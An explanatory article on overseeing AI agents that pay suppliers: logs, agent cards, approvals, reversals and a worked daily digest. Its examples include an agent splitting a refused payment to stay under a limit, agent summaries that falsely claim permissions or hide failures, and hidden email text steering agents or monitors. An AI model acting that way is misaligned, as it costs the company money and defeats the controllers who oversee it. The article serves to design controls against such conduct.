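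Agent Flight Recorder publishes one code for a whole batch, which reveals far less than a hash of a single account number. It also lets a company delete the contents of an event without breaking the chain. The company encrypts each event's contents, and destroying the key makes them unreadable while the hashes still match.

Permanently deleting the key for a single payment is awkward because the recorder calculates each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. If the company deletes only the key for the pallet payment, it can calculate the same key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the company must destroy or replace the batch's key material, which means first protecting the other 99 events with new keys. The company would also have to destroy or replace the master secret, since it can be used to regenerate the batch key. Giving each event a separate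 random key would avoid this problem, and storing 4,096 keys of 32 bytes each would take only about 130 kilobytes a day.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, and PPC Land reports that the approach has limits under the guidelines. Encryption that is safe now may be breakable in 20 years, and the company can't take data back from a public blockchain.

Keeping personal data out of the permanent part of the log is safer. The log could hold a supplier number, the amount and a salted hash, while the name, invoice and bank details stay in ordinary storage. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* describes a similar approach in the 2025 draft, in which an organisation deletes the separate identifying data so that what remains on the blockchain is anonymous. After the deletion, an auditor could still confirm that the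 agent paid $9,400 at 14:33, but could no longer use the log to identify the recipient.

The company may also have to show that it deleted only what it was allowed to. Otherwise, an administrator could delete the record of an embarrassing payment and claim it was for data protection. Crosby and Wallach's tree can provide this evidence if each entry has a label, such as the date when the company may delete it. The company keeps the hashes and labels of deleted branches, so an auditor can check that every branch had expired. In a test on four million system messages, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of the messages and 95% of the tree. The remaining hashes would need salts too, or someone might still be able to guess what the company had deleted.

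## Company cards and payment permissions for AI agents

A secure log can show the controller that an agent has paid the wrong supplier, but it can't limit how much the agent pays. Those limits have to come from the cards and bank accounts the agent uses. Several financial technology companies now sell cards and permissions made for agents, and these products differ considerably in what an agent may do before a person gets involved.

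### A card the agent can use but not change

Mercury, a US company that offers business accounts through partner banks, launched agent cards in August 2026. An agent card is a virtual card, which has a card number but no physical card. According to Mercury's help page *Agent cards*, an employee creates the card in Mercury's app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent then fetches the card number, expiry date and security code through Mercury's API, its interface for other software, and enters them at an online checkout. Nobody has to approve the purchase. The agent can't raise its limit, unfreeze its card or read the numbers of the company's other cards, and Mercury says customers can't switch these protections off.

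Suppose the example company gives its agent a card for buying software, with a limit of $1,000 a day, and hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying gift cards. The agent can waste up to $1,000 that day before the card declines further purchases. The company could reduce this risk by also restricting which sellers the agent can buy from. According to Mercury's launch announcement, it can restrict sellers by name or category.

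The card number is less well protected once the agent has fetched it. Mercury warns that the details then sit wherever the agent runs, including on the AI supplier's platform. A thief who found them there could spend up to the limit until somebody froze the card. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, reduces this risk with *Agent Cards*, which creates a new number for each purchase. Each number works at one merchant, up to the requested amount, and expires after the first authorisation or after 12 hours. Mercury lists subscriptions among the uses of its card, but *Agent Cards* can't yet pay for them because they charge the same number every month.

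A card limit doesn't restrict bank transfers, which the example company uses for most suppliers. An agent connects to Mercury with a token, a long password for software, and Mercury's *API Token Security Policies* warns that a token can open the account "just like a real user". *Vault API*, a Mercury product note by Mason, says agent cards are meant for "ringfencing your total exposure" to the cards a company hands over. They can do this only if the agent's token can't also send money. One of the two routes in Mercury's *Send Money* pays immediately, without running the company's approval rules, if the request comes from an internet address the company has listed. An agent with a $1,000 card and access to this route could send a $90,000 transfer. The company can prevent this by giving the agent a token with fewer permissions.

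PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* says the agent has its own audit trail, which somewhat overstates the records Mercury describes. Mercury lists the amount, merchant and date, as for any card, plus certain records of the requests that revealed the card number. It says it uses these records to run the service and look for fraud, but it doesn't say whether customers can see the requests. A company using the card still has to keep its own log of the instruction behind each purchase and the agent's model version.

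### Approving every payment, or only the doubtful ones

Mercury Command, an AI assistant that Mercury (2026) introduced in June, has much less authority. An employee types a request, such as paying the pallet maker $9,400, and Command fills in the details. The employee can change them, and nothing happens until she confirms. In Mercury's *Our security principles behind Command* (2026), the engineer in charge writes that his team assumed the language model would sometimes invent things, so after the employee confirms, Mercury's ordinary payment software makes the payment without the AI. Mercury also says that it logs every action and can trace it, though this is the company's own account.

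Command would suit someone who makes ten payments a day, but at 400 a day, the employee would be back to spending most of the day on approvals.

Ramp's Policy Agent requires less human involvement. It compares employees' expenses with the company's written policy and can approve them by itself. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* explains that uncertain cases go to a person. According to Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent*, automatic approvals may already be on for new businesses that use the default settings, so a company may have this arrangement without having chosen it.

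Ramp keeps a fairly good record of each decision. Its *Use Policy Agent for approvals* lists what the record contains: the agent's recommendation, its reasons, the policy text it cited, the policy version and any override by a reviewer. Most laws on financial records require less. However, the agent's stated reasons are no more reliable than any other explanation a model writes of its own work. Ramp claims the agent is 99% accurate, according to PYMNTS. At that rate, an agent making 400 decisions each working day would get four wrong a day, or about 1,000 a year.

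Ramp also keeps a general audit log, which only administrators and owners on its Plus plan can read. Ramp says the log doesn't record some administrator actions, including some of the steps in connecting other software. It tells customers to assume that an action they can't find isn't tracked, so an empty search doesn't show that nothing happened. If the controller becomes an administrator to read the log, she can also change the settings she is supposed to be checking.

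Advertising is a poor guide to how much approval a product requires. Slash, another finance platform, advertises that its assistant, Twin, can move money without human intervention. But Slash's help page, *How to Make Purchases with Twin* (2026), says Twin always waits for the user's approval and "There is no auto-buy mode." The help page is more likely to be right, because customers follow it step by step. Slash says its event log links each purchase to the original message, the person who approved it, the card and the merchant's response.

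### Why the agent needs its own login

Suppose the accounts-payable manager connects the agent to the payment system with her own login. At 14:33 the system records that she paid $9,400 to the pallet maker's new account. The log looks the same whether she made the payment herself or the agent made it while she was at lunch. If the payment turns out to be a theft, she can't use the log to show that she didn't make it.

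A shared login also gives the agent all the manager's permissions. Ramp's *How agents connect* says that agents act as the employee who signed in, with the same permissions. SecureAuth's *Ramp* warns that a connected agent can approve spending and issue funds without approval. SecureAuth sells software that restricts agents, so it has a reason to stress the risk, but its warning is consistent with Ramp's description. If the manager may approve payments to new accounts under rule 7, an agent with her login may be able to approve its own requests in her name, which would defeat the segregation of duties.

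Ramp has two partial remedies. Ramp's *Identity* illustrates the first with a purchase labeled as made by Claude on behalf of an employee named Dana. The label shows a reviewer that software was involved, but the agent still has Dana's permissions. The second remedy is better, but Ramp offers it only to early users. It gives the agent a separate identity, with its own secret key, limited roles and a named employee responsible for it. The agent appears in the approval chain under its own name, and an administrator can pause it without locking an employee out.

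Software companies already label agents' actions in their logs. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, for example, describes fields that show whether an AI agent performed an action and which session the action belonged to. If a payment log had the same two fields, the controller could find everything the agent did in a faulty session with a single search.

Mercury's other route for bank transfers holds each payment until an employee approves it. The approver can't be the person who created the agent's token, even if the company has turned off its general separation-of-duties setting.

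### Tying an approval to one payment

An approval protects the company only if the agent can't change the payment afterwards. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approvals outside the AI and tying each one to an exact amount, recipient and account.

The manager approves a $9,400 payment for the pallets to the pallet maker's account ending 4471. The payment system stores the approval where the agent can't edit it. When the agent requests the payment, the system compares the payee, account and amount with the stored approval. It pays only if all three match, then marks the approval as used. It would refuse a request for $94,000, a request with a different account number, or a second request for the same $9,400.

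In a looser design, the manager's approval only switches the invoice's status to "approved", and the agent fills in the amount later. One extra zero would then cost the company $84,600, and the log would still show a genuine approval.

Exact approvals are sometimes a nuisance, because the manager has to approve the payment again if the pallet maker adds $40 for freight. The company could let the amount differ by up to 1%, or $94, at little risk. But the account number should match exactly, because one changed digit can send the whole payment to a stranger. An exact approval also can't stop a forged request, so the manager should confirm any new account by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

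A payment system can also stop some duplicates without requiring approval. By default, Mercury's direct route refuses a payment with the same recipient, account, amount and method as one in the previous 24 hours. That would block a second $6,000 payment to one supplier, but not payments of $6,100 and $5,900. It would also block a second $2,000 payment for a genuine repeat order of cartons on the same day, so somebody has to deal with the refusals.

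### How much the agent can pay out before anyone looks

The example company's $1 million cap resets at midnight, and the controller reads about Tuesday's payments at 09:00 on Wednesday. A fault that begins at 00:00 on Tuesday can therefore run for 33 hours before the controller reads about it. In that time the agent can spend $2 million, using all of Tuesday's cap and all of Wednesday's. In general, the exposure is the cap multiplied by the number of cap periods, including partial ones, in which the fault runs before somebody stops the agent.

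The $2 million is the most the agent could misdirect before the controller opens the digest. If it sent every payment to the wrong place but kept to its usual pace during office hours, it would misdirect about $800,000 in that time. The total could reach $2 million only if a fault made the payments larger or more frequent, or if a thief took control of the agent.

The ceiling also assumes that the controller notices the problem the first time she reads about it. Each day she misses it can add up to $1 million more. If she doesn't read digests at weekends, a fault that begins at 00:00 on Friday can run for 81 hours before she reads the next one at 09:00 on Monday. In that time it can use four daily caps, or $4 million, unless the company stops the agent from paying at weekends.

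| Arrangement | Longest time before review | Most the agent could pay wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap, midnight cut-off, digest at 09:00 | 33 hours | $2 million |
| Cap lowered to $850,000 | 33 hours | $1.7 million |
| Extra review at 17:00 of the day's payments so far | 17 hours | $2 million, or $1.2 million after a normal day's payments |
| Cap and digest both run from 09:00 to 09:00 | 24 hours | $1 million |
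| Payments to new accounts wait for the controller | 33 hours | $2 million to existing accounts, none to new ones |

Lowering the cap helps only a little, because the company has about $800,000 of genuine payments to make each day. A separate cap for each supplier would help more. If no supplier could receive more than $20,000 a day without approval, a fault affecting one supplier could cost at most $40,000 in the 33 hours.

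A second review at 17:00 roughly halves the time a fault can run, but the fault could still use two days' caps. A fault that began just after 17:00 on Tuesday could use whatever remained of Tuesday's cap and then all of Wednesday's before 09:00. If the agent had already made its normal $800,000 of payments on Tuesday, the faulty payments could total $1.2 million.

Moving the cut-off takes almost no effort and halves the ceiling. If the cap and the digest both run from 09:00 to 09:00, the controller reads about each cap period just as it ends. The next $1 million becomes available while she is still reading, so the agent should make no more payments until she finishes.

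A hold on payments to new accounts is useful because those payments are the most likely to go to a thief. But a 24-hour hold is too short for this company. A payment that the agent requests at 02:00 on Tuesday would leave at 02:00 on Wednesday, seven hours before the controller reads about it. The hold should last until she has reviewed the payment. Slash applies a stricter rule, according to its *How to Connect Twin to Your Slack Workspace* (2026), which describes Twin as sending transfers to existing recipients.

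The same calculation applies to cards. If an agent's card has a $1,000 daily limit that also resets at midnight, the company can lose $2,000 before the 09:00 digest, half before midnight and half after. A monthly limit of $30,000 gives the agent about the same budget, but a thief could spend all of it in the first hour.

### Which payments the company can get back

The final loss depends partly on how the agent paid. Many US companies pay suppliers through ACH, a network that moves money between bank accounts in batches. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, lets a company reverse a payment only for specific errors and within five banking days of settlement, according to its *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). Stockman Bank's customer guide, *Reversals*, lists these errors as a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate, or a wrong date that made a payment late or a collection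 early.

If the agent pays the carton supplier $2,000 instead of $1,800, the company has to reverse the full $2,000 and send a corrected payment, because it can't reverse only the extra $200. Stockman Bank also requires the reversal within 24 hours of discovering the error, so a controller who finds the mistake at 09:00 on Wednesday has until 09:00 on Thursday. With a daily digest, she finds it well within the five-banking-day deadline for reversals, which a company that reconciled its bank account monthly would usually miss.

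Even a reversal sent in time can fail. The recipient's bank doesn't have to process it, and may return it if the account has too little money left. An honest supplier will probably still have the money or will subtract it from the next invoice, but a thief will have moved it out of the account.

If a forged invoice deceives the company into making a payment, that payment doesn't fit the list of errors very well, because the company made it exactly as it intended. The company's bank can still ask, for any reason, that the recipient's bank return the money. Under the rule in Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024), the recipient's bank may refuse, but it must reply within ten banking days. The company may therefore wait two weeks for an answer while the thief has the money.

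Mercury uses its normal dispute process for agent cards, including for fraud by outsiders who steal the card number. It holds the company responsible for what its agent buys, as it would for an employee's purchases. The company could dispute a charge for software that never arrived, but it would probably have a weak case if the agent had bought the wrong software.

Wires are harder to recover. Glama, a directory of AI tools, lists a connector for Mercury whose instructions tell agents to confirm each payment with the user because payments are "largely irreversible (wires especially)". This is a developer's warning, not a banking rule, but it is a prudent assumption for wires and also for real-time payments, which leave almost no time to stop a mistake. The company could let its agent send routine payments by ACH and require approval for the other types. Mercury already sends international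 wires through its approval queue.

### Records that cross company boundaries

Even a complete log covers only the company's own side of a transaction. In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer records an order from the customer's account, the agent's supplier records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

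The example company could have the same problem if the manager asked for prices on 470 pallets and the agent ordered them. The pallet maker would have a valid order, and the bank would have a valid payment. Only the company's log would contain the manager's instruction, "prices only", and the pallet maker would have little reason to trust a log that its customer controls.

Luitel proposes a task reference, a unique identifier for each job that is attached to every request and appears in each firm's records. It contains no names or account numbers and gives the agent no authority. The agent's authority comes from a separate record of the user's limits, which the agent's supplier signs and links to the reference. The seller checks the order against those limits before accepting it. The pallet maker's system would refuse the order because the agent was allowed to ask for prices but not to buy.

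The proposal would work only if all the firms adopted it. Large online retailers might, but a pallet maker that still emails its invoices probably won't for some time.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, already provides some of these records. Suppose the manager wants the agent to spend up to $2,000 on labels while she is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, she sees and approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls. This approval is called an open mandate. When the agent finds labels for $1,800, the seller signs a description of the order. The agent then signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, both tied to the seller's description by a hash. The seller checks the purchase against the manager's limits, and the provider of the card details checks the payment. Each side of the transaction produces a receipt.

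In a dispute, these documents show what the manager allowed, what the seller offered and what the agent agreed to pay. If the seller later claimed the order was for $2,800, the hash wouldn't match.

The documents don't show whether the manager's limits reflected her original request. The agent drafts the limits from that request, and AP2 doesn't cover how the agent does this. If she asked only for prices and then approved a purchase limit without reading it, the documents would support the seller. Luitel would also keep her original words so that an investigator could compare them with the limits.

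AP2 also doesn't specify how long firms must keep the documents or how another firm can obtain them, and Luitel notes that it doesn't specify who bears the loss. Its first version covers cards, with real-time bank transfers listed as a future addition, so it wouldn't cover most of the example company's supplier payments.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026. Luitel explains that the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. It wouldn't expressly require records that connect one firm's systems to another's. In a February 2026 draft paper, NIST proposed starting with agents that work inside organisations and perhaps dealing with public-facing ones later.

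Until a standard exists, the company can put its own payment number in the reference field of each bank transfer and ask suppliers to record it. The number for the pallet payment, P-20931, would then appear in the company's log, on the bank statement and in the pallet maker's books. Staff at all three firms could use it to find the transaction quickly, which matters when the company has only a few days to reverse it, though the number wouldn't prove that anyone authorised the payment.

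## A daily digest of an agent's payments, worked through

The payment number P-20931 helps someone who already knows which payment to look for, but at 09:00 on Wednesday the controller doesn't know that yet. She has 400 payments from Tuesday, a log of 4,096 entries and other work to do before lunch, so the digest has to show her which payments to open first.

### Digests that companies already use

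COSO's guidance, by Emett and colleagues, gives the example of a compliance team that circulates a weekly summary of detected violations of the company's AI policy. The summary includes the detection figures, notable incidents, the version and configuration of the model, the data sources, and any planned changes to the detection rules. The last three items help the reader judge the summary itself. If the model changed on Thursday or a data source became unavailable, a week with few detected violations is less reassuring. A weekly summary would be too slow for payments, though, because the company has only five banking days to reverse a mistaken ACH transfer.

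QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program for small businesses, has something close to a daily digest. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* says that the program's agent can match payroll and bill payments by itself, and that "AUTO" and "RULE" badges mark the transactions it posted. The badges let an accountant tell the agent's entries from her own. The transactions appear in a feed that Intuit calls a "daily financial checklist" and says lists both finished tasks and items that need review. But a feed usually changes during the day, so a company that wants to prove what its controller saw at 09:00 would have to save a copy.

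Meow, which offers business bank accounts, suggests in *The Agent Morning Briefing* that customers ask an AI assistant each morning for balances, pending transactions, yesterday's outflows and any charge that differs from its recent average. It advises them to leave the assistant's payment permissions off. Because this briefing uses the bank account's records, it could reveal a payment that the agent never logged, but it would miss one that a spending limit refused before the request reached the bank. Amazon Business' *Spend Anomaly Monitoring* offers a weekly email about unusual purchases, but it covers the whole company's buying, not an agent's actions.

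Digits, which sells accounting software, puts more emphasis on review by exception, in which accountants read a list of flagged transactions instead of the whole ledger. According to its *Introducing the Agentic Close*, an accounting firm writes its review rules in plain English, and the software turns them into fixed checks that run on every new transaction. A rule might flag expenses above a certain amount, or transactions with no supplier.

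Digits claims that its checks run without hallucinating. That may well be true once a check exists, but the software can still misunderstand the English instruction used to create it. "Flag anything over $10,000 to one supplier" could refer to a single payment or to a day's total. A check built on the single-payment reading would always miss two $6,000 payments made on the same day. A company can find such mistakes by trying each new check on a few invented payments. Digits also resolves clear-cut problems automatically, and a digest should list those fixes because nobody approved these changes to the books.

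### Tuesday's digest

The example company needs parts of all these designs. In the table, rule 7 still requires approval for new bank accounts, and the company has added a rule requiring approval for any single payment above $10,000. In the actual digest, each figure would link to its log entries.

| Line | Tuesday, midnight to midnight | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Log, ledger and bank each show 400 payments and $803,150 | Moves on, because they agree |
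| New suppliers | 3 payments, $4,250 | Checks that each approval names the supplier, account and amount |
| Changed bank details | 2 payments, $10,600, including $9,400 for pallets | Checks that somebody phoned the supplier |
| Payments above $10,000 | 2 payments, $25,500 | Compares the invoices with the approvals |
| Possible duplicates | 2 payments of $1,450 for one invoice | Asks the bank to reverse one |
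| Possible split payments | 2 payments of $6,000 to one supplier, 20 minutes apart | Stops further payments to that supplier and investigates |
| Refused requests | $12,000, over the limit; $3,300 to an unapproved account | Looks at what the agent did next |
| Retries | 6 requests sent again, one under a new payment number | Looks for a payment made twice |
| Reversals | $760 from Friday, not yet returned | Chases the bank |
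| Held invoices | 40 new and 12 older, the oldest from six days ago | Asks who is dealing with the oldest |
| Due but unpaid | Rent, $18,000 | Finds out why |
| Changes | Agent's instructions, version 31 to version 32, at 17:40; no change to the model, payment rules or digest rules | Checks who approved the new instructions |
| Random sample | 20 of the 389 payments that no rule flagged | Compares invoice, order and delivery receipt again |

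The totals should come from the agent's log, the ledger and the bank. The bank's figure is the most important because the agent can't alter the bank's list of payments, but it could make the ledger agree with its log by inventing an entry. If the bank showed 401 payments instead of 400, the controller would start with that discrepancy. On Tuesday the totals agree, although four of the payments are wrong.

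Agreement also means little if the data are old. Emett and colleagues describe a marketing team whose AI kept producing summaries after one of its data sources had stopped updating. The summaries left out a major competitor's new product, and nothing in them suggested a gap. The team then added automatic checks that its data were current. Likewise, if the bank's feed fails at 18:05, the digest should state that the bank total is incomplete. It should also state its cut-off time, because if the agent corrects an entry at 08:15 on Wednesday, the digest and the live ledger will differ when the controller opens them both.

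For the pallets, the controller opens P-20931 and finds the manager's approval at 14:31. If nobody phoned the pallet maker about the new account, she phones them herself, because the call is probably her best chance that morning of discovering a forged email.

The $1,450 duplicate comes from the one retry that used a new payment number. The other five retries, including the one for the pallets, reused their original numbers.

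The split payment is more serious, although the supplier may have been owed the full $12,000. The payment system refused a $12,000 request at 11:05, and the agent then sent the same supplier $6,000 at 11:10 and another $6,000 at 11:30. The controller should search older logs for the same pattern, because an agent that splits one payment to stay under a limit may do it again with a larger one.

No money left the company in the $3,300 case, but it still needs attention. Someone emailed the agent asking it to use a new account, and rule 7 stopped the payment. Somebody should phone the supplier and, if the email was forged, warn the staff who approve new accounts. A digest that listed only completed payments would omit the attempt.

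The rent line depends on a list of expected payments that someone other than the agent maintains. Without that list, the digest would have the same weakness as in COSO's missing accrual case, where the log had no entry to find.

Three of the 11 flagged payments are wrong: the second payment of $1,450 and both payments of $6,000. The fourth wrong payment was for cartons at 10:00. The agent misread a delivery of 450 cartons as 500 and paid $2,000 instead of $1,800. No rule flagged this payment because it was an ordinary amount to a familiar supplier at its usual account, and the agent's record shows a perfect match.

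### What the controller leaves behind

Her review needs its own record, with the decision, the reason, the documents she opened and the time for each flagged payment. Ramp keeps similar information for employees' expenses, along with decisions on exceptions and any of the agent's assessments that somebody removed. The removed assessments are worth keeping because a reviewer who wanted to approve a bad expense might first remove the agent's objection.

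*How I Built AI Agents to Close the Books*, a finance chief's account from OnlyCFO, shows how a review can work day to day. The agent reconciles prepaid expenses, which are costs a company pays before it uses the service, and posts a digest in Slack, a workplace messaging program, with the worksheet and a file of proposed journal entries. An employee called the preparer fixes what the agent flagged and adds a tick to the message. The agent rereads the files to check that the problems are fixed, and a second employee signs off. Nothing reaches the ledger automatically. OnlyCFO reports that the work fell from about two hours to about five minutes, which is one team's own estimate for one task.

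The tick is convenient, but it shows only that the preparer finished, and an auditor would have to work out the rest from the files. The example company could keep the message and require a short reason next to each flag. It should store the reasons where the agent can't edit them, preferably in the separate copy that protects the log.

Problems that take longer than a morning to resolve belong in what Emett and colleagues call a remediation log, which records each problem, its root cause, the corrective action and the results of later tests. The entry for the duplicate might record that the agent created a new payment number after a timeout, that the controller requested a reversal at 09:40, and that a developer changed the software to reuse the original number. On Friday somebody simulates ten timeouts and adds the result. Without that test, the company would have dealt with Tuesday's $1,450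 duplicate but wouldn't know whether the software change prevents another.

### How many payments to check

Properly checking a payment means opening the invoice, the order and the delivery receipt, which might take three minutes. At that rate, checking all 400 payments would take 20 hours, so the company would need two and a half people working eight-hour days to check one agent.

Random sampling is much quicker, but if the controller checks only 20 payments, she will probably miss all four of Tuesday's errors. The chance that a particular wrong payment falls outside her sample is 380 in 400. If it does, the chance that the next one also falls outside is 379 in 399, and so on. The chance of missing all four is

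380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 × 377/397 = 81.4%.

She therefore finds at least one of them 18.6% of the time. To raise that to 95%, she would have to check 211 payments, which would take ten and a half hours. Even then, she would find only about two of the four on average, because 211 is just over half of 400.

Rules help because they flag payments that are more likely to be wrong. The 11 flagged payments take her 33 minutes to review and include three of the four errors.

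| What the controller checks | Time | Wrong payments found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 20 hours | 4 |
| 20 at random | 1 hour | 0.2 |
| 211 at random | 10 hours 33 minutes | 2.1 |
| The 11 flagged payments | 33 minutes | 3 |
| The 11 flagged payments and 20 of the others | 1 hour 33 minutes | 3.05 |

These figures depend on her recognising a wrong payment when she opens it and on how well the rules pick out wrong payments. If the rules did no better than random selection, the 11 payments they chose would contain about 0.1 errors on average.

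Checking the 20 extra payments looks like a poor use of an hour. One of the 389 payments that no rule flagged is wrong, and a sample of 20 has a 5.1% chance of including it (20 divided by 389). To have a 95% chance of finding it, she would need to check 370, which is nearly all of the day's payments.

A clean sample doesn't show much either. If none of the 20 is wrong, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 53 of the 389 are wrong. She should therefore record "no errors in 20 of 389" rather than "no errors in unflagged payments".

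The sample is still worth an hour because it is the only line in the digest that tests the rules. If the controller checked only flagged payments, she could go years without learning that the agent misreads delivery receipts.

### Ten rows or every row

In CFO Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, Alyona Mysko, a former finance chief who founded Fuelfinance, argues that checking every line of an agent's work removes the benefit of using one. She recommends audit logs and clear rules for exceptions, so that someone who used to check 3,000 rows would check 10.

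Her objection to checking everything is sound, since it would take 20 hours. But the figure of ten rows in 3,000 seems to be an illustration, not a measurement, and it would make a poor target. At that rate, the controller would open one or two of Tuesday's 400 payments, yet three flagged payments were wrong and she could clear eight more only by looking at them. The number of payments she opens should follow from the rules and the sample. If a company starts with ten, somebody will eventually loosen the rules to reach it.

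Aaron Levine, finance chief of the planning software company Prophix, is stricter. His team uses agents to update forecasts and explain differences from budget. He told CFO Upside that a person still approves every action, which keeps the process auditable. He compares AI to a junior accountant whose work needs review.

Levine was talking about forecasts, and his team probably has far fewer actions to approve than the example company has payments. But a wrong forecast is also easier to correct than a wrong payment, so if approving every forecast makes sense, it is odd to stop approving every payment just because there are more of them. This is a problem for companies that let agents pay first, because they skip approval where mistakes cost the most in order to save time.

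Requiring an employee to approve every action is only as useful as the attention she gives each one. Atlar, which sells software for managing company cash, gives each action its agent suggests an approve button and a reject button. Atlar's *Agentic workflows, new agent architecture, skills, and more* describes an "Approve all" button that confirms several suggestions with one click. If an employee used this button on 30 payments, the log would show 30 approvals, and an auditor couldn't tell whether she had read the details of any payment.

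Coupa, a supplier of purchasing software, offers a compromise in which its agent prepares payments but a person or a separate system must approve each release. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, the agent prepared 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of use. That is an average of 171 payments and about $1.4 million per batch. At three minutes a payment, checking every payment in a batch would take eight and a half hours, so an approver probably looks only at the total and the unusual items.

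That would also be review by exception, but before the money leaves. The example company could do the same by holding Tuesday's payments until the controller has read the digest on Wednesday. The arithmetic wouldn't change, but she would cancel the duplicate instead of asking a bank to reverse it. Suppliers would wait a day longer, which hardly matters on an invoice with 30 days to pay. The company could still let the agent pay urgent invoices immediately, up to a much lower cap.

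### Who should write the digest

Ordinary code should produce the totals, the counts and the lists of payments. A developer can test it, and it will count the same 400 payments the same way every time. But it will connect the refused $12,000 payment with the two $6,000 payments only if someone has written a rule for split payments.

A language model can spot a pattern that nobody anticipated and explain it in a sentence. The agent itself is the easiest model to ask, since it already has the details. It might write, "Completed 400 payments. One payment exceeded a limit and was resolved." That summary is arguably true, but the controller would probably skim past it.

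Some evidence on agents' summaries of their own work comes from notes they write for themselves. When the record of a job grows too long for a model to handle at once, the software has the agent write a summary, drops most of the earlier record, and continues from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared such summaries with a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do. On a fresh set of test tasks, 1.3% of the summaries from one small open model and 0.1% from another claimed a permission the agent didn't have. Invented restrictions were more common, at 2.4% and 1.2%.

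In one of the false permissions, the agent wrote in its summary that Ben Mehta had approved a change, although he had already withdrawn his approval. Chu reran the rest of the job four times, and the agent made the change twice. It never made the change when the false sentence was replaced with neutral text. If the accounts-payable manager approved the pallet payment at 14:31 and withdrew her approval at 14:32, a digest with this kind of mistake would hide a violation of rule 7.

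The percentages may not carry over to a finance agent, because Chu used small models and invented tasks, and the summaries were for the agent, not a person. The true rates in the experiment may also have been higher, because two AI readers looked only at summaries that a simple program had already flagged. Human readers who checked some of the AI readers' judgments also found more problems.

Chu cites a report in which OpenAI flagged summaries from training that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. These made up 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. The summaries did not come from products in use, and OpenAI reported that better grading lowered the rate in later training. A company still has little reason to let an agent write the only report on its own mistakes.

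A separate model should be less biased towards the agent's work. Anthropic has used one to monitor how customers use Claude to operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains that a model first summarises each interaction, cutting up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few hundred. It then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually for one customer, and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. If the overall summary suggests misuse, a member of staff reads the cited interactions and a random selection of others.

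Summarising in two stages can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button on a website is harmless, but thousands may be a scheme to defraud advertisers. The model also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically described. For payments, a similar system might flag five new suppliers that share one postal address, even if nobody had written a rule about addresses.

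Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether the interaction was harmful. These are good results for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Anthropic was grading its own system. Sumers and colleagues found the overall summaries very reliable in practice but gave no comparable percentages, because those summaries contain broader inferences that are harder to score.

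The standard was also looser than an accountant would want, because a summary passed if it was "mostly" accurate or complete. Leaving one digit out of an account number might be a minor fault when checking whether a customer is sending spam, but not when checking who received $9,400. If 2% of payment summaries lacked something important, the example company would get eight of them a day.

Missing information is particularly hard to catch because, unlike a false statement, it gives the reader nothing to look up. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested ways to detect omissions automatically, using 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were the same except that one lacked a particular fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision.

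Each method's score is how often it rated a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 50%. The best method that only read the text scored 64%. The paper's own method changes the fact in the source document and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. If changing a figure leaves the probability the same, the summary probably never mentioned that figure. This method scored between 76% and 83%, depending on the model.

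Even that method is of limited use to a controller. Somebody has to choose which fact to test, and the score fell to about 60% after Karkehabadi and colleagues adjusted for harmless changes in wording. The study also doesn't measure how often models leave facts out, because the researchers removed them on purpose.

There is a simpler solution for payments. The company already knows which facts must appear, so fixed code can list all 11 flagged payments, both refusals and the change of instructions before any model writes anything. A separate model can then add a short commentary that cites payment numbers, and the code can check that every number and amount it cites exists in the log. If the commentary leaves out the split payment, the controller still sees it in the list.

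The separate model also needs some protection, because a supplier's email might contain hidden instructions to leave the payment out of reports. Sumers and colleagues withhold their exact prompt to make their summariser harder to attack. The example company could go further by giving the model amounts, dates, suppliers and rule results but not the text of emails. The commentary would be less detailed and the model might miss a forged letter, but a supplier would have much less chance to influence the model.

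### Errors that take weeks to show

The daily digest mostly compares Tuesday's payments with fixed rules. Some errors appear only when somebody compares many Tuesdays. If the agent misreads the carton receipt the same way every week, the company overpays by $200 a week, or $2,600 over a quarter. No daily total will look strange, but by the end of the quarter the company will have paid for 6,500 cartons and its warehouse will have counted in 5,850.

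Fraud can also be regular enough to look normal. A supplier that bills $9,800 a week stays below the $10,000 limit each time and collects $127,400 in 13 weeks. The payments might be for a legitimate cleaning contract, but a quarterly list of suppliers whose invoices are repeatedly just under a limit would give someone a reason to check.

The controller learns much more from the random samples when she combines them across days. If one unflagged payment is wrong each day, her daily samples of 20 have a 65% chance of including at least one error after 20 working days, and a 96% chance after 60. If she finds no errors in 20 days, she has checked 400 unflagged payments and can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.75% of all unflagged payments are wrong. That is roughly three a day, compared with a limit of 53 after a single sample with no errors.

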